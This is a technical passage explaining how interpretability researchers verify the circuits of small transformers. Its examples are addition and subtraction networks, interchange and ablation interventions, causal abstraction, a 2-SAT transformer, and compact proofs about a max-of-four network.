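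Now suppose we combine pairs 4 and 3 first. In 44444+55556 both are possible carries, and the same rule again gives "no carry", which is wrong here because a carry arrives from the lower pairs. The rule has discarded the possibility of a carry, so combining the lower pairs later cannot restore it, and the leading digit comes out as 0 instead of 1. Both top pairs sum to 9 in 1% of random questions, and a carry then arrives about half the time, so a network that merged these pairs this way would get about 5,000 questions in a million wrong.

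The order matters because the network receives the high digits first. By the time it has read the second digit of the second number, it has both digits of pairs 4 and 3 and could already combine them. To do that safely, it needs a rule whose result can still be "possible":

- If the higher pair is definite or has no carry, keep that result.
- If the higher pair is possible, take the result of the lower pair.

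Under this rule, two possible carries combine into a possible carry. Grouping the pairs differently doesn't change the final result, as long as the pairs stay in order and a carry that is still only "possible" after the units counts as no carry.

The pseudocode that Quirke and colleagues published for the five-digit network avoids the problem by nesting the calls from the units upward, combining pair 1 with pair 0 and then adding pairs 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The published algorithm is therefore correct. But if a network combines the high pairs early, we have to know which rule it uses, and a diagram labeled only "TriAdd" does not show this. In a later version of the paper, Quirke and colleagues describe their left-to-right algorithms as progressively refining the uncertainty about carries, which fits the three-valued rule much better.

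### Matching sub-tasks to nodes

Quirke and colleagues label nodes by position, layer and component, counting from zero. For example, P10.L0.H1 is head 1 in layer 0 at token position 10, which holds the units digit of the second number. They used four kinds of evidence to work out what each node does.

The first step was mean ablation, which meant replacing a node's output with its average over many questions and recording which answer digits went wrong. Ablating P10.L0.H1 affected A5, A4, A3 and A2 but not A1 or A0. This is expected if the node computes the resolved carry out of pair 1, because A2 depends on that carry directly, the higher digits depend on it whenever it cascades, and A1 and A0 don't depend on it.

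Attention patterns show which digits a head reads. A head that computes ST for pair 2 must read both digits of that pair, so checking the patterns quickly rules out most candidates.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a head's output vectors vary most across many questions. Plotting the vectors along these directions shows how many different outputs the head gives. An ST head should show three clusters, for definite, possible and no carry. Several heads did, but the plots for two others in the five-digit network could be read as showing either two or three clusters. Quirke and colleagues say that the pseudocode would work with small changes either way.

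Finally, they sorted questions into classes by the steps they require and checked which classes had more errors when they ablated a node. If the errors occur only on questions with cascades, the node probably handles cascades. Some nodes in the five-digit network affect only a small share of questions even in a sample enriched with edge cases, so they might look useless in an ordinary random sample.

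They rejected two hypotheses before they settled on a third. One surviving early formulation still used yes-or-no flags, as in much of the one-layer account. With SS for "sums to 9", it gives the carry into A3 as

$$SC_2 \ \text{ or } \ (SS_2 \text{ and } SC_1) \ \text{ or } \ (SS_2 \text{ and } SS_1 \text{ and } SC_0).$$

This also adds correctly, but it needs one more clause for each additional pair, and each clause is longer than the one before. Ablation showed that the network computes A5 with five attention heads and five MLP layers, so the third hypothesis had to use no more than that, and its pseudocode stays within this limit.

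The five-digit network uses 36 nodes, according to the 2024 paper, compared with 21 in the one-layer network. A later table gives 22 heads and 15 MLP layers for a five-digit network, which makes 37. Either number is small enough for a person to go through the nodes one at a time. Another five-digit network, which also made no errors but trained for fewer steps, uses 46.

The nodes are less orderly than an engineer would make them. In one six-digit network, the ST nodes come in a more or less random order, one of them duplicates another, and two heads share each base addition. The five-digit network calculates a carry for A2 twice. It makes a fresh estimate from the tens digits and uses the value from position 10 only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think it learned the cruder estimate early in training, when that was enough for about 90% accuracy, and kept it.

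### Where the node map falls short

The experiments show more clearly what the heads do than what the MLPs do. Quirke and colleagues had no equivalent of the cluster plots for MLP layers. When ablation showed that a head and the MLP at the same position both mattered, they assigned the sub-task to the two together. They say they could not tell whether the head's output at position 10 has two states or three, and the MLP might convert one form into the other.

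The published pseudocode also has a problem in how it assigns computations to heads. In it, the first-layer head P11.L0.H1 computes the resolved carry out of pair 3 from the ST value of pair 2 and the resolved carry of pair 1, which the first layer computes at positions 8 and 10. But a first-layer head at position 11 can read only the digits, not what the first layer computes at other positions. Either this head recomputes the whole carry from the digits, in which case the values at positions 8 and 10 are not its inputs, or a second-layer head reads those values. The pseudocode assigns no computation to any second-layer head, although the map of a five-digit network lists several that matter.

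The arithmetic in the pseudocode is correct, and ablation supports many of the individual roles, but the pseudocode does not give a complete sequence of steps from the question to the first answer digit. To satisfy the commuting condition, each step would need inputs that the network can supply. The gap is in the resolved carry, the sub-task that distinguishes these networks from the one-layer network that failed.

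### Reusing the addition circuit

Quirke, Neo and Barez verified something as simple as addition because engineers should have less left to verify in a larger network if they can insert a verified circuit and the network uses it. To test this, the researchers copied the weights of a two-layer, three-head addition network into a new network with three layers and four heads, then trained the new network on both addition and subtraction.

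They tried three versions. In the first, they copied the weights once and let training change them. In the second, they copied the original attention heads back in every 100 training steps. In the third, they copied back both the attention heads and the MLP layers every 100 steps. Only the first version quickly became accurate at both operations.

For one of the resulting networks, they counted how many of its 96 useful nodes each type of question relied on, and how many of these were among the 48 nodes that came from the addition network:

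| Type of question | Useful nodes, out of 96 | Inserted nodes, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 (64%) | 42 (88%) |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 70 (73%) | 40 (83%) |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 53 (55%) | 29 (60%) |

Many nodes came to perform more than one function. A head that originally computed the sum of a digit pair typically learned to subtract each digit from the other as well. Nodes for carries adapted to borrows, which can cascade in the same way because a pair of equal digits borrows only if the pair below it does. Other heads read the operator and the sign of the answer, and the network uses these to select the right result.

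This is a lot of reuse, but it helps verification less than one might expect from the percentages. The 61 nodes that addition relies on include 19 that did not come from the addition network, and six of the inserted nodes no longer matter for addition. The weights of the inserted nodes have also changed. Quirke and colleagues would therefore have to establish again, for the new circuit, whatever they had established about the original. The versions that kept the original weights would have avoided part of this work, but they trained poorly. One network, in which they repeatedly restored the original weights of both heads and MLP layers, made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million.

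Starting with accurate addition weights also does not guarantee accurate addition after further training. An eleven-digit network that began with addition weights got 11,066 addition questions in a million wrong after training on both operations. A network with the same number of layers and heads that learned both operations from scratch made no addition errors. The difference could be chance, since there was only one network of each kind, but the inserted circuit evidently did not keep addition accurate. In a later version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch share nodes in the same way, so the sharing seems to come from the similarity of the tasks and not from the insertion.

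Quirke and colleagues did not call these mixed networks known-good, and the accuracy condition alone would rule out most of them. Of twelve networks that started from addition weights and trained freely, one made no errors on either operation, and the rest made at least two errors per million on one or both. The subtraction circuits were also harder to identify. One mixed network starts predicting the sign of the answer at the first digit, since a number that begins with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger of the two. That prediction is sometimes wrong, which Quirke and colleagues note makes a very low loss harder to reach.

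### What the later versions claim

Quirke and colleagues have since revised the paper several times and retitled it *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The ninth version covers 44 networks. A later version covers 46, of which 16 do addition, 7 do subtraction and 23 do both. According to its tables, 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors per million on each operation they had learned. Subtraction alone was the least reliable task. Of two six-digit subtraction networks that differed only in their random starting point, one made 2 errors per million and the other made 3,889.

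The main claim has also changed. The version with 46 networks addresses what one can say with confidence about the algorithm in a low-loss transformer. It presents evidence for the resolved carry as closing a gap in earlier analyses. If that gap existed, the 2024 announcement came before anyone had tested the central step by intervention, and the first condition of known-good, that the circuits are understood, had not been fully met.

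Most of the new evidence comes from four networks, one addition network and one mixed network each for six and eight digits. Quirke and colleagues copied internal values from one question's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. They found that several heads deliver the resolved carry to the position where the network outputs the answer digit, and that an MLP there combines it with the base sum. When they changed the carry signal gradually, the MLP's output switched abruptly from one value to the other, both in mixed networks and in addition networks of five sizes. A component that handles a yes-or-no carry should behave this way, and the result supplies some of the evidence about MLPs that the earlier work lacked.

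They also tested whether their node maps were complete by destroying the output of every node not on the map. A five-digit addition network still worked, which is good evidence that its map leaves out nothing essential. The mixed networks still selected the right operation but got some digits wrong in subtraction.

The missing nodes were heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. They are very important as a group, but ablating any single one has little effect because several of them carry the same information. Restoring about ten of them in the six-digit network brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, while adding nodes at random had little effect until there were about 80. In the eight-digit network, a single head is mostly responsible for delivering the borrow.

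Across the accurate networks, Quirke and colleagues find the same sub-tasks in an order that the algorithm allows, though in different heads and with different amounts of duplication. For most of the 46 networks, this finding depends on automated searches and ablation, and the maps become less detailed as the networks grow. Some of the tests on the mixed networks used only one training run per network. Quirke and colleagues have shown that the resolved carry arrives and that the network uses it, but not which head, if any, selects the digit pair that determines the carry. In the largest networks, they could not determine where the running carry comes from.

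## How do interventions test a circuit, and what can they miss?

An intervention means changing a value inside a running network and recording how the output responds. Quirke and colleagues did this when they copied a carry from one question's run into another's. Reading a value without changing it gives weaker evidence, because the network may never use that value, as with the carry bit in the table network. Most of the evidence that a component carries out a step of an algorithm comes from interventions, and different kinds of intervention can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

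### Removing a component's output

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that has no connection to the current question. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation, which Quirke and colleagues used, substitutes the component's average output.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another question, chosen at random.

Suppose a head outputs 1 if the units pair carries and 0 if it doesn't, and later layers add one to the tens digit whenever they receive more than 0.5. With random digits, the units carry 45% of the time. Under zero ablation the network never carries, so it gets 45% of questions wrong. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the network makes the same errors. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another random question, which is the wrong bit whenever the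 two questions' units carries differ. This happens 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time. The errors under all three ablations show that the network depends on the head.

Now suppose the head outputs 1 on every question, and later layers depend on that constant. Mean and resample ablation both replace the 1 with another 1, so nothing changes. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which could make every answer wrong. Someone who used only zero ablation would conclude that the head is essential to addition, though its output contains no information about the digits.

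This disagreement also occurs in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of pre-trained language models, reports that zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which ablation they used.

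Even a well-chosen ablation shows only that the answer depends on a component. If ablating a head makes the tens digit of a sum wrong, the head might supply the carry, one of the input tens digits, or the finished answer.

### Moving a carry between two sums

An interchange intervention can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces a component's value in the base run with its value from the source run, and compares the new output with what the algorithm predicts.

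In this example, the base input is 23+45 and the source input is 17+36. The hypothesis is that one attention head, at the last digit of the question, computes the carry from adding the units digits.

1. Run the network on 17+36. The units sum to 13, so the carry is 1. Save the head's output.
2. Run the network on 23+45. The units sum to 8, so the carry is 0 and the normal answer is 68.
3. Run 23+45 again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the rest of the network continue.
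4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With the carry set to 1, the tens digit becomes 2+4+1 = 7 and the units digit stays 8, so the prediction is 78.

The prediction is useful because 78 is not the right answer to either question. Other results would suggest other explanations:

| Output after the insertion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 78 | The head supplies the carry and nothing else that affects the answer |
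| 68 | The network doesn't use the head for the carry, or something else overrides it |
| 73 | The head supplies the whole units sum, both the carry and the digit 3 |
| 53 | The head supplies enough to determine the source's entire answer |

Two more runs make the test stricter. In the reverse direction, inserting the value from 23+45 into 17+36 should remove the carry and change the answer from 53 to 43. As a control, inserting the value from 81+14, which also has no carry, into 23+45 should leave the answer at 68. If the control changes the answer, the network uses something in the head's output besides the carry.

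Researchers repeat this over many pairs and report the share of outputs that match the prediction, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its output. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces each part's value with the value it takes on a random input that gives the matching variable the same value. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can receive values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

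Suppose the hypothesis is that the head in the example records whether the units sum is even or odd. In 23+45 that sum is 8, so scrubbing may replace the head's value with its value from 17+37, where the sum is 14, also even. If the head supplies the carry, the answer changes from 68 to 78, and the hypothesis fails.

Scrubbing is worse at catching a hypothesis that is too detailed. Someone might claim that the head records both units digits exactly, when it supplies only the carry bit. Scrubbing would then replace the head's output only with values from sums with the same units digits. Those sums all have the same carry, so the answer would never change and the hypothesis would pass.

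Palumbo and colleagues discuss a related problem, which Scheurer and colleagues raised in 2023. Suppose a network computes 1/x at some point, but the hypothesis is that it stores x there. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so scrubbing cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Interchange interventions cannot either, because they also test the hypothesis only by the final output.

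Causal abstraction generalises the interchange test. An algorithm abstracts a network if every permitted change to the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network that leads to a matching result. A permitted change can alter several variables at once, for example by taking the carry from one sum and the tens digits' sum from another. The changes could also include values that no input produces, but according to Sutter and colleagues, researchers in practice use only values that arise from running other inputs.

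The variable may not be confined to one head or a few neurons. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding it, trains a reversible map from a layer's vector to new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable, swaps their values between runs, and maps the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then tests the map on separate input pairs.

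### Rare failures in a sampled test

Interchange tests normally use a sample of input pairs, so they can miss rare cases just as accuracy tests can. Suppose researchers think that a head supplies the resolved carry out of the hundreds pair, but it actually uses only the hundreds and tens pairs. Its value is wrong when both pairs sum to 9 and the units carry, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45%. With random source sums, the interchange accuracy would be 99.55%, and a test of 200 pairs would have a 41% chance of finding no failures. Using 455+546 as the source would reveal the error.

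Searching for a circuit makes sampling error worse, because the researcher tries many candidates and reports the best. In GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, He and colleagues measured this effect. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They calculated how often swapping each possible set of 14 attention heads changed the answer as predicted, over a fixed population of 2,048 prompt pairs. This gave them exact values to compare with sampled estimates. They considered false claims that some small set of heads exceeds a given success rate, where the best set falls half a percentage point short. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 38% of the time, and those from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time.

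Their alternative keeps running interventions until the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of a false claim to 5%. They tried it on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller circuit works took more interventions because they had to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000.

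These certificates concern success rates on prompts drawn from a distribution, often with a threshold of 90%. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. As with accuracy tests, no number of random prompts can certify that a swap always works.

### Components that cover for one another

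Ablating a component may have little effect if another supplies the same information, as with the borrow heads in Quirke and colleagues' mixed networks.

Interchange tests have the same weakness, but running them in both directions can help. Suppose two heads each compute the units carry, and later layers add a carry if either head outputs one. Inserting a carry into one head during 23+45 gives 78, as predicted. But removing the carry from one head during 17+36 leaves the answer at 53 instead of the predicted 43, because the other head still outputs a carry. A researcher who only inserted carries would get a perfect score and miss the second head.

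Duplicates can also hide a wrong description. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if an interpretation misdescribes two redundant components, replacing one with its description may leave the output unchanged, because the other still supplies the correct value. They propose replacing components in every combination, but note that there is no efficient way to evaluate their formulation of this test. A network with 36 useful nodes, like the five-digit adder, has about 69 billion subsets of nodes.

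Testing components separately and adding up the effects can miss interactions between them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* proves that when two pathways enter the same component, the effect of changing both can differ from the sum of the separate effects.

### Several explanations for one network

Equally accurate networks can have different circuits. He and colleagues found this in recurrent networks they trained to track odd and even, and also in language models. Three models from one family all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest set of heads that passed the swap test contained two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

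A single network can have several explanations, which is more troubling for verification. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks on toy tasks, where they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour without error, different interpretations of the same circuit, and different algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations in that study grew sharply with the size of the network.

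Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches using different inputs find circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even replacing the examples with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit.

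How consistent and task-specific a circuit is also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are similar across examples of a task, but they also overlap heavily with circuits for unrelated tasks, mostly because they include the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary between examples of the same task.

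To show that a network's outputs are correct, one explanation is enough if it accounts for the output on every allowed input, even if another explanation does too. But if two explanations are known to agree only on the inputs tested so far, they may predict different outputs on the rest, and nobody yet knows which to trust.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by qualities such as simplicity and how hard an explanation is to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Simplicity might therefore not determine which explanation of a single network to choose.

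Researchers can check their methods on networks whose circuits they know in advance. The InterpBench benchmark does this with transformers trained to follow a known program because, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, no established method is known for finding a unique or provably correct circuit in a real-world transformer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. That could help show that a finding transfers from one model to another, but not that the original finding is correct.

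### How much work can the translation do?

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that any network can match any algorithm if the translation between them is unrestricted, depends on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to recover the input exactly.
- At every layer, some internal vector would lead to each possible output.
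- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

No translation could match the threshold network for the carry bit to the lookup algorithm, but that network is not a counterexample. Its hidden unit keeps only the sum of the digits, which violates the second assumption. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly preserves its whole input at every layer, if we ignore rounding.

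Their experiments show that people can find such translations in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task like He and colleagues', where the model has to decide which of two people receives something. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they got perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. Those models had random weights, so the accuracy must have come from the map. They could also align the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately, even though those models had failed to learn the task.

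With linear maps, accuracy rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task and became nearly perfect only once training was complete. A useful test should behave this way, so the result supports the common practice of allowing only linear maps.

That restriction assumes that networks store each variable linearly, in its own directions in the vector space. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that neural networks store some concepts in other ways. If the assumption is false for a variable, a linear test could reject a network that does implement the algorithm. A test that requires each variable to have its own neurons is stricter still and rejects more networks. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

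In practice, flexible maps do not make every proposed algorithm appear to match the network. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On another task, comparing pairs of objects, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small in that case, so a larger one might have succeeded.

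### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues address part of this problem by checking the internal states as well as the outputs. Their main case is a transformer that solves 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining two conditions with "or", such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments.

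The network had two layers and was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that it works in three steps:

1. The first layer parses the formula, storing each clause at the position of its second condition.
2. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons each respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy.
3. The output combines these neurons with "or", giving "satisfiable" if any of them is active enough.

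An abstraction function translates the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables, and a concretization function translates in the other direction. Having both allows four checks, called axioms. Equivalence requires the interpretation to predict the network's internal state, and replaceability requires the network's answer to stay the same when the interpretation replaces part of its computation. Each has a component version, which tests one step at a time, and a prefix version, which tests everything from the input up to a given step.

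The table gives upper 95% confidence limits on how often each axiom failed:

| Axiom | Parsing | The 34 neurons | Final "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The parsing step matched on every test formula, and applying the 3/N rule to 80,000 of them gives an upper limit of 0.004% on the mismatch rate. This counts "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. Ignoring order is reasonable because order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer, but requiring it to match raises the limit to 84.9%.

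The 34 neurons are harder to describe. Palumbo and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each one, and these trees got the state of at least one neuron wrong on up to 18.2% of formulas. They also tried a simpler description, in which a neuron turns on if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. This got at least one neuron wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas, but substituting it for the network's own computation changed at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore choose the description that matches the internal state less well.

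The trees also don't describe a correct algorithm for 2-SAT. Under the printed rules, one neuron turns on if a formula holds when only x₀ and x₁ are true, unless it also holds when only x₁ and x₃ are true. Another neuron has the same rule with the two assignments reversed. Only those two assignments satisfy a formula that requires x₁ to be true, x₂ and x₄ to be false, and exactly one of x₀ and x₃ to be true. Both neurons stay off for this formula, and no other neuron turns on under its rule, so the interpretation gives the wrong answer, unsatisfiable. The network itself may still classify the formula correctly.

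The replaceability results also depend on the value the concretization function gives to neurons that are on. The abstraction function counts a neuron as on if its value is above 0.5, but the concretization function sets an "on" neuron to 2. Without this boost, replacement changed up to 24.9% of answers with the trees and 13.5% with the simpler description. Palumbo and colleagues explain that the network sometimes adds up moderate activity from several neurons, which a plain "or" doesn't capture.

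One experiment damaged the interpretation by replacing 1% of its parsed clauses with random ones, to see whether the prefix axioms were worth checking. The component scores for the later steps didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own correct values. The prefix equivalence error for the final output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, so only the prefix test showed that the damage reached the answer.

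Palumbo and colleagues applied the same axioms to a network that Nanda and colleagues had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda and colleagues had concluded that the network represents numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometric identities. This interpretation matched on every test input when Palumbo and colleagues treated internal values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values from the middle step to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so checking the axioms on all of them would have been easy.

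For part of the 2-SAT network, the researchers went beyond sampling. They used the attention weights to calculate the least attention that the second condition in a clause could give to its own clause, whatever the rest of the formula contained. For every clause but the first, this was more than half of the total. In the first clause, any remaining attention goes to the opening parenthesis, which contains no useful information. This result applies to every possible formula, but it covers only where the head attends, not what the rest of the layer does with the information.

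## Can knowledge of the circuit shorten a proof about every input?

The proof about attention in the 2-SAT network covers a single head. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned from the weights about an entire transformer, from its input to its answer. They wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a network's behaviour can take less computation than running the network on every input, and they chose about the simplest transformer to try it on.

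### The largest of four numbers

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The network has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Over all inputs, the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, so a typical network got thousands of sequences wrong.

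Because there is no MLP, one can multiply the weight matrices together in advance. Apart from small adjustments for position, this turns the network into three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The scoring table $S(q,t)$ determines how strongly the head attends to the number $t$ when the last number in the sequence is $q$.
- The copying table $V(t,c)$ contains the amount that attending to $t$ adds to the score of the answer $c$.
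- The direct table $D(q,c)$ contains the amount that the last number adds to the score of $c$ without going through the head.

For the sequence $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$, the final score of the answer $c$ is

$$\ell(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, V(t_i, c) + D(t_4, c), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{S(t_4,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(t_4,t_j)}}$$

The trained tables show that the network attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The scores in $S$ hardly depend on the last number, and they rise by about 1.24 each time $t$ goes up by one. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In $V$, the entry for answering with the attended number is on average about 22 points higher than the others in its row. The entries in $D$ are small. Position barely matters. When Gross and colleagues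 removed its effect on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, because some other entry in the row of $V$ is larger than the entry for the number itself. All four numbers are below 7 in only one sequence in 7,000, so a network would have been trained on about 55 such sequences.

### A theorem and a computation

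A compact proof has two parts. The first is a procedure $C$ that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and returns a number, together with a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M$$

The second part is a record of running $C$ on one particular network. If $C$ returns 0.95, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The theorem needs proving only once and is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs.

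The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so it does not assume that the network attends to larger numbers. Knowledge of the circuit only guides the choice of $C$. If the interpretation is wrong for some network, the number $C$ returns is low but still valid. Interchange tests lack this safeguard, since a wrong description can pass them.

The simplest choice of $C$ is an exhaustive check, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

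These proofs fall short of a complete formal guarantee in two ways. Like Somani's proofs, the theorems assume exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues describe how to allow for rounding but leave that work for later. They also only sketch the proof of the theorem behind the procedures that need the least computation.

### How a few sequences stand for many

The first shortcut uses pure sequences, Gross and colleagues' term for sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right on the pure sequences that match a given sequence, it must be right on that sequence too.

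In the sequence (49, 50, 48, 47), the largest number is 50, the last is 47, and the other two places hold 49 and 48. The two matching pure sequences put the same number in both of those places, giving (49, 50, 49, 47) and (48, 50, 48, 47).

To see how they bound the original, suppose the rival answer is 49, and that full attention to 50 would put the answer 50 ahead by 20 points, full attention to 49 would put it behind by 20, and attention to 48 or 47 would favour neither. These copying values are invented, but the attention follows the measured rate, falling by a factor of 3.44 with each step down.

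| Sequence | Attention on 50 | Attention on 49 | Lead of 50 over 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 50, 48, 47 (pure) | 83.8% | 0% | 16.8 |
| 49, 50, 48, 47 | 71.5% | 20.8% | 10.1 |
| 49, 50, 49, 47 (pure) | 62.3% | 36.2% | 5.2 |

The lead for the mixed sequence must fall between the other two. If 50 has an attention weight of 1, then 49 has 0.291, 48 has 0.084 and 47 has 0.025. Each lead is 20 times a fraction whose numerator is the weight on 50 minus the weight on 49, and whose denominator is the total weight. The fractions are 1/1.193 and 0.419/1.606 for the pure sequences, and 0.709/1.399 for the mixed one. The mixed numerator is the average of the two pure numerators, and the mixed denominator is the average of the two pure denominators. A fraction formed this way always lies between the two original fractions.

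If the head attends more to one position than to another, the averages become weighted averages, and the conclusion still holds. The direct path cannot change the conclusion either, because all three sequences end in 47.

If 50 is in second place and 47 is at the end, each of the other two places can hold any number from 0 to 49. That makes 2,500 sequences, but checking 50 pure ones covers them all. The saving grows quickly with length. A sequence of twenty numbers would have 18 free places and about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to fill them, but there would still be only 50 pure sequences to check.

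With this shortcut, if the pure sequence with two 49s fails, the proof covers none of the sequences that contain a 49, even though the network may answer most of them correctly. If 45 of the 50 pure sequences pass, the proof covers 45², or 2,025, of the 2,500 sequences. With 18 free places instead of two, the proof would cover only 15% of sequences at the same pass rate.

### Cheaper proofs, weaker bounds

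The number of steps needed to check every pure sequence grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, because each check involves three numbers. Gross and colleagues therefore call this the cubic proof. They wrote 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 that avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives average results over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
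|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified scoring table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified direct table | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Both tables simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Scoring table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Same, with the direct table simplified | 2²¹ | 28.3% |
| Simplified direct table, cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

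The brute-force estimate looks high. One run of a network with 8,320 weights should take fewer than 100,000 operations, so running it on every input would take about 2⁴⁰ operations. Even by that count, the cubic proof takes about 30,000 times fewer operations.

To use less than cubic compute, the proof has to ignore which smaller numbers appear in the sequence. It can do this because attention falls quickly as numbers get smaller. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, full attention to the largest number usually keeps the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while full attention to a wrong number could raise a wrong answer by about 43 points relative to the right one. A number one step below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it can raise a wrong answer by about 13 points. For a number three steps below, the effect is only about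 1.1 points, and it no longer matters which number it is.

The procedure therefore sets a gap, usually between 1 and 5, for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. It covers only sequences whose smaller numbers are all at least that far below the largest. It counts all other sequences as failures, so about 6.9% of inputs are counted as failures for this reason alone.

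A naive search for good gaps takes longer than brute force, but Gross and colleagues count only the computation needed to check the gaps afterwards. This is normal for proofs, whose length doesn't include the time spent finding them, but it means the operation counts in the table exclude the search.

The other large loss comes from splitting a sum into parts. Suppose two parts of the network contribute +10 and −10 for one value of a number they share, and both contribute 0 for another value, so the total is always 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately combines the 0 from one value with the −10 from the other, which gives a minimum of −10. If one part varies mainly with the shared number, the procedure can average that part over everything else and add the average to the second part before taking the minimum. In this example, that gives the correct total of 0. Averaging this way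 doubles the bound, from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

The 0.0003% bound in the last line of the table is close to no proof, since it covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63, since there are exactly 57 of those and they contain no smaller number that could draw the head's attention away from the largest.

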